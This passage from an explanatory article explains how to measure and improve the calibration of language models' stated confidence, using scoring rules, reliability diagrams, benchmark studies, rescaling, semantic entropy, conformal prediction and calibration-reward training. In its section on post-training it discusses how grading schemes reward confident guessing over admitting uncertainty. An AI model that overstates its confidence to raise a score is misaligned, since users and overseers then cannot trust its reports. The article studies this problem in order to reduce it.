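$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when *c* equals *q*, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, because a model can get a perfect ECE with stated confidences that differ from the true chances.

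*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulation of 100,000 questions, each with its own probability of being answered correctly. An estimator that always gave 50%, the overall accuracy, had an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. Another estimator, which used each question's difficulty but not the answer, had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. So an estimator, like a probe, can score well just by recognising hard questions. Xia and colleagues therefore also check whether the confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes, and most of the ten methods they tested on real models did poorly.

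### Reliability diagrams and bins

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against stated confidence, bin by bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The table gives the data for Claude Opus 4.5's diagram in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025). Nel asked five models about 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. For each question, Claude Opus 4.5 had to state the probability that the outcome would be "yes".

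| Stated probability | Questions | Average stated | Outcome was "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15% | 19% |
| 20–30% | 42 | 25% | 33% |
| 30–40% | 31 | 36% | 35% |
| 40–50% | 36 | 44% | 33% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 57% | 35% |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64% | 72% |
| 70–80% | 24 | 75% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 16 | 85% | 69% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 70% |

The model's forecasts were informative but too extreme at both ends. The drop from 72% to 54% could easily be chance, given standard errors of 8 and 10 points.

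The ECE for these forecasts is 0.120. Merging neighbouring bins lowers it to 0.103 with five bins and 0.078 with two, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a wider bin. Narrow bins can inflate the ECE, because each contains few answers and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add up. A perfectly calibrated model that spread 200 answers evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.07 on average. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and answers, but the Brier score does not use bins.

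A calibration score also depends on what the stated confidence refers to. Nel reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse. But GPT-5.2 stated more than 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", as the prompt required, its answer would have been "yes" almost every time, and about 40% of its answers would have been right. It was right on 65%, so it must often have answered "no" and stated its confidence in that answer. Its average confidence in its own answers was 80%, which is 15 points (0.15) above its accuracy. That gap is still larger than Claude's 4.5 points, but much smaller than 0.395.

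### Calibrated on average, wrong in every group

Suppose that 20 of the 40 answers at 60% confidence in the worked example were about history, with 18 right, and the other 20 were about maths, with 6 right. The 60% confidence matches the combined accuracy, but it is 30 points too low for history and 30 points too high for maths. Calibration within subgroups is stricter because it requires that *P*(*Y* = 1 | *C* = *c*, group) = *c* for every group. An engineer has to choose the groups in advance and can't make them too small, since accuracy measured on 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 points.

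*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for six kinds of question. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated an average confidence of 84% and answered 98% correctly. On logic questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, it stated an average of 81% and answered 42% correctly. On a test with three SAT questions for every LSAT question, its average confidence would be 83.4% and its accuracy 83.7%, so it would look almost perfectly calibrated.

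### Hard and easy questions

The same study covered 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers preregistered it, committing to their analyses before seeing the results. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

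Some of this pattern follows automatically if confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, because confidence will then be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. Sorting tests by their measured accuracy can exaggerate the effect, because bad luck on a test lowers the measured accuracy and makes the model look overconfident.

Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could set in advance. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability, so the researchers could compare the model's confidence with that instead of with a single right or wrong outcome. For guesses within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, and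 the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

The five models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Some of them may have memorized the life tables. About 71% of the answers from both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of this, according to a language model used as a judge. The hard–easy effect remained when the researchers excluded every answer with any such sign.

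Reasoning models were not always reliable. In another test, the models were told that a set of answers was their own and asked how confident they were that each was correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false. OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were true, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. A quarter of the questions are about physical scenes, a quarter require precise arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a specific word from a well-known book. The rest have practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability.

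Guessing at random and honestly stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which the researchers use as their baseline. Five of the 15 models scored worse. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always stating own accuracy |
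|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

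The last column is a fairer comparison than the baseline. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than an honest guesser, but its confidence was still informative, because it scored better than the 0.220 it would have got by always stating 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence scored no better than a constant, and Flash-Lite's scored much worse than one. Among the three leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro got much of its good score from high accuracy, while the human tester's confidence improved most on a constant.

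The top scores are too close together to rank. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is plausible for a mean of 0.1, the choice of 200 questions alone gives each score a standard error of 0.014. The human score also comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Because the questions range from simple arithmetic to pure guesswork, a model can score well by recognising which type each question is.

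### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

Calibration looks much worse on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 difficult academic questions. The leaderboard reports the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. In the worked example, this gives 0.116 instead of the ECE of 0.09, so the leaderboard's figures aren't directly comparable with ECE.

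In the copy of 24 November 2026, six of the top seven models have a reported calibration error, ranging from 20 to 51 points. All but one of the 20 lowest-ranked models have errors between 70 and 89. Part of this difference reflects accuracy, because a model that always states 100% confidence has an error equal to its share of wrong answers. The top model was right on 54.8% of the questions and had an error of 39, while constant 100% confidence would have given 45. The second- and third-placed models were both right on about 46%, but their errors were 20 and 51. The second was far better calibrated, while the third did little better than it would have with constant 100% confidence.

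The organisers' choice of questions also raises the calibration errors. They considered a question only if several leading models of the time got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, if the models did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. If the organisers keep only those 200, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error is 80 percentage points.

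The errors of the models used for this filtering are therefore weak evidence of their calibration on ordinary questions. The problem also affects newer models, though less, to the extent that they make the same mistakes as the older ones. But the filter can't explain the gap between 20 and 51 in two models with the same accuracy, unless their mistakes overlap very differently with those of the older models.

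### An audit of newer models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. In one condition, the models had only the documents that contained the answer. In the other, they had to search the whole collection. The table covers two of the models and includes all their answers that came with a stated confidence.

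| Model | Documents | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Only the relevant ones | 98.5% | 82.9% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole collection | 97.7% | 78.9% | 18.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Only the relevant ones | 91.8% | 89.4% | 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Whole collection | 88.2% | 80.5% | 7.7 |

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, so its confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes. Fable 5 used a wider range, and was right on 95% of its answers at 90% or above but only 65% of those in the eighties. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a joint leader on ConfidenceBench, had an average stated confidence of 99.9% here but was right on 85% of its answers. A model's calibration on one kind of task is evidently a poor predictor of its calibration on another.

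The measured gaps may be too large because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". A more lenient grader accepted 46 more answers across the six models and two conditions, or about four per model and condition. GPT-5.6 Sol had 21 answers marked wrong when it was given only the relevant documents, and about 19 of them would have to be correct to eliminate its gap, so grading errors on that scale probably explain only part of it. The small number of questions is a bigger limitation, since three attempts at one question are not independent. Sánchez also used Fable 5 as an assistant on the paper.

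### Whether models know their own abilities

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated even if it reflects only which questions are hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026) argue in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that this is all it reflects. They asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether each could solve problems from six benchmarks, then compared the models.

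The main test compares two models on questions where one says it can succeed and the other says it can't. If confidence reflects a model's own abilities, the confident model should do better on those questions, whichever of the two it is. Kendall's τ measures whether differences in confidence and performance go in the same direction. It is 1 if they always do and 0 if the two are unrelated. It averaged 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad maths. On all but one benchmark, even this small association disappeared between models with similar overall accuracy.

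The exception was MATH, a set of competition maths problems, where the signal came mainly from pairs that combined a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one. The reasoning models often solved the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they define self-knowledge as judging an ability without using it. That definition is reasonable for studying introspection, but a user who wants a reliable confidence estimate may not care how the model arrived at it.

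They also sampled one or two models on each benchmark 20 times and checked how well the share of "yes" replies predicted success. The average judgement of all the models predicted success better than the model's own replies in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group's judgement and 0.622 for the model's own. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging over many models cancels their individual biases, so the group could predict better even if each model's replies carried some information about its own abilities.

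Other evidence suggests that models have some self-knowledge. The paper cites a 2025 study by Binder and others in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than outside observers did. Kumaran and colleagues also found a link between confidence and declining to answer. But neither result shows that an ordinary model can tell which questions it, in particular, will get right.

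Another result suggests that yes-or-no replies leave out information the models produce. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the text a model wrote while judging its chances of answering correctly, such as the number of hedging words. On legal questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the model's own replies. The classifier also scored higher on maths and general academic questions.

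The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the claim, that the yes-or-no statements models make before answering reveal almost nothing about how their abilities differ. A company that sends each question to whichever model states higher confidence should first check, on its own questions, that the more confident model is right more often.

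## Attaching a confidence or error rate to an answer

Measuring calibration does not improve it. To attach a more reliable confidence or error rate to an answer, engineers can rescale the model's output probabilities, prompt the model for a number, compare several sampled answers, or use the model's past errors to set a limit on its error rate. Developers can also train a model to give accurate probabilities that its answers are correct. These methods differ in the access and resources they need and in what they guarantee.

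### Rescaling the output probabilities

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number, *T*, before the softmax:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three possible answers have logits of 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the top answer has a probability of 0.84. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.63. An engineer fits the temperature in three steps:

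1. Run the model on a few hundred questions that it wasn't trained on, and save the logits and the right answers.
2. Find the value of *T* that minimises the average log loss, −ln *P*(right answer).
3. Divide the logits by that *T* for every new question.

Temperature scaling comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which reported that newer networks were often worse calibrated than older ones even though they made fewer mistakes. The method was the simplest and fastest remedy tested in the paper, and often the most effective.

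Dividing every logit by the same positive number *T* keeps them in the same order, so the top answer and the accuracy don't change. With more than two options, however, it can slightly change how different questions rank by confidence. In calibration, *T* changes only the reported probability, while the temperature setting in chatbots uses the same formula but affects which tokens the software draws.

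*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also describes Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to a yes-or-no score *s*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with *b* set to zero, so a score of zero always means 50%. Allowing other values of *b* can correct for a change in how often the model is right. For example, the probe in an earlier section gave an answer a probability of 0.8, which fell to 0.5 once we accounted for the low share of right answers in real use. Platt scaling makes the same correction with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.39.

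### Why token probability isn't the chance of being right

Rescaling works best when the model chooses from a fixed list, because each option then has its own probability. The probability of a long answer is the product of its token probabilities, and it measures how likely the model is to write exactly that text. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.98, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.13, even if every statement in it is true. The probability that the model states the same facts in any wording is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but the result is no longer the probability of any event.

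Token probabilities can also be far too high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the average probability of the answer tokens in a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model had usually settled on an answer during the reasoning, so the answer tokens only repeated it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36, close to the 0.37 that a constant confidence of 100% would have given. But the small differences between the probabilities still predicted which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.72. The probabilities therefore contained useful information but were on the wrong scale, a problem that Platt scaling can reduce.

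### Asking the model for a number

A user can ask a chatbot for an answer and then for the probability that the answer is right. This takes a few extra tokens and no access to the model's internals. Alternatively, the user can ask whether the answer is true and use the probability of the token "true" as the confidence, which requires access to token probabilities. Neither method guarantees that the confidence matches how often the answers are right.

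How well stated confidence tracks answer quality depends heavily on the model. Goloburda and colleagues measured how well it ranked answers by quality, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 0.855, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.437, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.427.

An engineer can correct a model's confidence figures using past results. If the model gave 200 past answers with 90% confidence and 150 were right, the engineer reports 75% whenever the model outputs 90%. The 75% estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The correction can't help much if the model outputs 100% every time, because every answer then gets the same corrected figure, the model's overall accuracy.

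Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, get more out of past results by looking up similar questions:

1. Collect past questions, the model's answers, one or more confidence scores for each answer, and whether the answer was right.
2. Set some of the questions aside as a reference set. Convert all the questions into vectors that represent their meaning.
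3. For each remaining question, find the most similar reference questions and record how similar they are and how many the model got right.
4. Train a small classifier to predict from these figures and the original scores whether the answer is right. Use it on new questions.

Suppose a model's confidence in an answer is 90%, but it answered only three of the ten most similar questions correctly. A classifier trained on past cases can learn how much to lower the 90%. Mbacke and colleagues report that their classifiers consistently outperformed the original confidence scores, although the best type varied by task. Part of the gain presumably comes from recognising difficult questions, so the classifier may be less useful for choosing between two answers to the same question.

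### Comparing several answers

A model that knows an answer tends to repeat it, and one that is guessing tends to vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score that compares meanings instead of wordings:

1. Ask the same question several times, with a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
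2. Group answers that mean the same. A second model checks whether each answer implies the other. "Vienna" implies "Austria" but not the reverse, so these two are different answers.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If ten answers fall into three groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If all ten were in separate groups, it would be 2.30 nats. Counting answers this way requires only their text, while another version weights each answer by its probability and so requires token probabilities.

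If all ten answers fall in the same group, the entropy is 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the method can't detect a mistake the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as false and arbitrary answers.

An entropy of 0.80 isn't the probability that an answer is right. The share of answers in the largest group, 70% in the example, looks more like a probability, but with ten samples it has a standard error of about 14 points. It also needs to be checked against known correct answers, because a model can give the same answer 70% of the time and be right much less often.

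Recent comparisons don't show a clear advantage for semantic entropy over methods that need less computation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes it as consistently better than token-level confidence in tests by Farquhar and colleagues. But on the single-answer questions used by Goloburda and colleagues, semantic entropy scored 0.589 and the average token entropy of one answer scored 0.593. In Dardini and Calegari's tests, token entropy did better than semantic entropy on all four tasks.

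Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia, school maths and programming. The two best overall compare every pair of sampled answers. One of them, Deg, is essentially one minus the average similarity. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, with a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, Deg is 1 − (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.46. But on the questions used by Goloburda and colleagues, Deg scored 0.555, and average token entropy scored higher. Ou and colleagues also found that the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

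Repeated sampling estimates how often the model solves a problem, but a user usually wants to know whether the answer on the screen is right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these as capability calibration and response calibration. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time and states 60% confidence, that figure has zero error as an estimate of capability, but its expected Brier score for a single answer is 0.24 because each answer is either right or wrong.

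Capability matters more to an engineer deciding how many attempts to pay for. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97% chance of solving it at least once in four. Yang and colleagues predicted this kind of success for Qwen3-8B on competition maths. For 64 attempts, predictions from a probe trained to estimate capability had a mean squared error of 0.013. Predictions based on whether one sampled answer was right had an error of 0.154, because one result is a poor guide to the other 63.

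### Setting an error rate with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one, although a poor score leads to large sets. For a multiple-choice test, the score could be one minus the probability that the model gives an option:

1. Run the model on 999 calibration questions, and record the score of the right answer to each.
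2. Sort the scores. For an error target of 10%, take the 900th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new question, return every option with a score at or below the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.80, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives the three options 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, the method returns the first two. For *n* calibration questions and an error target α, the position of the limit in the sorted list is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

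The guarantee requires the 999 calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 questions is equally probable. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It falls within the limit if its rank is 900 or lower. The probability of this is exactly 90% if no scores are tied, and ties can only raise it.

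The 90% is an average over questions. Suppose 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the sets contain the right answer for 99% of the easy questions but only 54% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets miss the right answer for 46% of the hard questions. If the engineer can identify the hard questions in advance, setting a separate limit for each group gives 90% in both.

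The long-run rate also varies with the set of calibration questions, and for a given set of 999 it is typically within one or two percentage points of 90%.

The guarantee covers how often the set contains the right answer across all questions, so the error rate can be higher among sets with only one answer. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets hold a single answer, the other 500 hold every option, and 100 sets miss the right answer. A set with every option always contains the right answer, so all 100 mistakes are among the single-answer sets, and 20% of those are wrong.

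If users need a single answer, an engineer can instead choose a confidence threshold and measure the error rate above it on fresh test questions. If 300 answers are above the threshold and 6 are wrong, the measured error rate is 2%, with an upper 95% limit of about 3.9%. The estimate also holds only if new questions resemble the test questions.

Free text has no fixed list of options, so Conformal Language Modeling samples answers, discarding weak ones, until the set is likely enough to contain an acceptable answer. Manchingal and colleagues list later versions that don't need logits, and others that make an answer less specific so that it is more likely to be true. If the model never produces an acceptable answer on 15% of questions, no set of its samples can reach a 10% error target.

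### How post-training and grading can reward guessing

The methods described so far adjust a finished model, but part of the problem may come from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a chatbot.

Training a model to predict text tends to make its token probabilities calibrated. Suppose a model gives 90% to predictions that come true 75% of the time. Its average log loss on them is 0.65, and lowering the probability to 75% would reduce the loss to 0.56, so training pushes the probability toward 75%. The reinforcement learning that follows rewards good answers and doesn't include this correction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

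Kalai and colleagues prove that a text predictor calibrated before post-training must still make some false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A chatbot can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but this would make its text less like its training data. It would then no longer be calibrated in the sense of the proof, though its stated confidence could still be accurate.

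Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots rarely attach a confidence to their answers because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, so guessing always beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

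Their remedy is to tell the model in every question to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target, *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The average score for answering is positive only if *p*, the chance of being right, is above the target *t*. For a target of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2.

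The argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but the paper doesn't measure how much benchmark grading has influenced the training of actual chatbots. The incentive to guess exists wherever developers use such scores as a reward or to choose between versions. Access to a search engine doesn't remove it, since guessing can still raise the score whenever the search finds nothing.

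Post-training doesn't always make stated confidence less well calibrated. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and others in which chatbots' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. On LifeEval, the test based on life tables, the models trained to reason at length were also better calibrated. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

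### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write an answer and a confidence *q*. The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

As before, *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

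$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The remaining term, *p*², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favors giving the best answer. With *p* = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.27 for stating 90%.

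Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward contained only the squared error, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. Replacing the squared error with the log loss, which has no upper limit, causes a similar problem even when right answers earn a point. If the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would earn more on average by giving an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence.

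RLCR is closely related to the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose *t* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever *q* is above *t*. If the points for each question are multiplied by 2(1 − *t*), the average score over *t* is 2*qY* − *q*², which is the RLCR reward.

The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, so Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. The classifier is a second 7-billion-weight model trained to predict whether the first one is right.

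| Method | Accuracy, same dataset | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

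After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's ECE equalled its share of wrong answers on both sets of data, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same results. On the original dataset, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more of the answers were right. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed but the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which shows the harm more clearly.

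The comparison favours RLCR somewhat, because the ordinary model was not trained to state its confidence. But most of the improvement came from the reward, not from having the model analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Adding that analysis to the ordinary model only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without it reached 0.09. This shorter version of RLCR used 113 tokens per answer, compared with 249 for the full version and 92 for the ordinary model.

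On maths, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. A short round of training on written examples before RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

RLCR's stated confidences can also contradict each other. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences for different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across several different sampled answers, RLCR's total was close to 100% on the original dataset but exceeded it on others.

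### Ambiguous questions, new data and long tasks

An ambiguous question can make a confidence score too high. If a model uses the same reading of the question every time and gives the same answer, the entropy of its answers is low, but the user may have meant something else. Goloburda and colleagues found that models hardly ever asked for clarification when questions were vague. Gemma 3 12B's uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on questions it got wrong.

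Questions with several right answers cause the opposite problem. If the model splits its probability equally among *N* right answers, the entropy is ln *N*, even though every answer is right. For a question with 12 right answers, such as one asking for a desert animal, that is 2.5 nats. The table shows how well four methods ranked answers, averaged over five models.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions | All three |
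|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |

Semantic density, which scores an answer by how close other sampled answers are to it in meaning, did best on ordinary questions but not when other kinds were added. No method scored above 0.43 on all three kinds together. An engineer who expects vague questions should therefore check for ambiguity separately. One way to do this, cited by Mbacke and colleagues, is to generate several clarified versions of a question and compare the answers to them.

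A change in the data affects every method that relies on past results. In the table for RLCR, the classifier's ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24 on the other datasets, and RLCR's from 0.03 to 0.21. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee. In the example with easy and hard questions, if the share of hard ones rises from 20% to 60%, the sets contain the right answer only 72% of the time with the same model and limit. Rechecking the error rate on a fresh sample of labelled questions can reveal such a change, but only after it has happened.

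Long answers need a confidence for each claim. When a report makes 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36% if the errors are independent and 95% if they always occur together. Semantic entropy also works less well on long texts, since two accurate biographies that mention different facts don't imply each other and would count as different answers.

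In tasks with tools, an early mistake, such as opening the wrong file, can make every later step look consistent. In Sánchez's audit, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 when they had to search a whole collection of documents. Sampling ten answers means running the whole task ten times, which takes a lot of compute and may be unsafe if the model sends emails or changes files. For conformal prediction, the exchangeable unit is a whole task, because the steps within a task depend on each other. The 999 calibration cases must therefore be 999 finished tasks with known outcomes.

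The comparisons above offer little guidance here because Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models, and Ou and colleagues tested trivia, school maths and short programs. An engineer who deploys an agent has to measure its error rate on complete tasks of the kind it will perform.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on access to the model and the number of labelled examples available. Methods can be combined, for instance by using semantic entropy as the score in conformal prediction.

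| Method | Access | Data and cost | What it guarantees | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Logits | A few hundred labelled examples; no extra runs | The top answer stays the same; no error rate | Choices from a fixed list |
| Asking for a number | Text only | No labelled examples; a few extra tokens | Nothing | A quick first check |
| Correcting scores with past results | Text only, if the scores need no more | Hundreds of labelled answers or more; almost no extra computation | Nothing, but usually well calibrated on similar questions | A stable task with regular checks |
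| Semantic entropy | Text only, or token probabilities for the weighted version | No labelled examples; about ten runs, plus comparisons | Nothing; misses repeated mistakes | Short factual answers from a closed model |
| Conformal prediction | Whatever the score needs | About 1,000 labelled examples; no extra runs for a fixed list | The set contains the right answer at the chosen average rate, if the data are exchangeable | Users who can work with a short list of answers |
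| Calibration training | Weights | Thousands of labelled examples and a training run; roughly 20 to 160 extra tokens per answer | Honest confidence earns the highest reward, but training may not reach it | Developers who train their own model |
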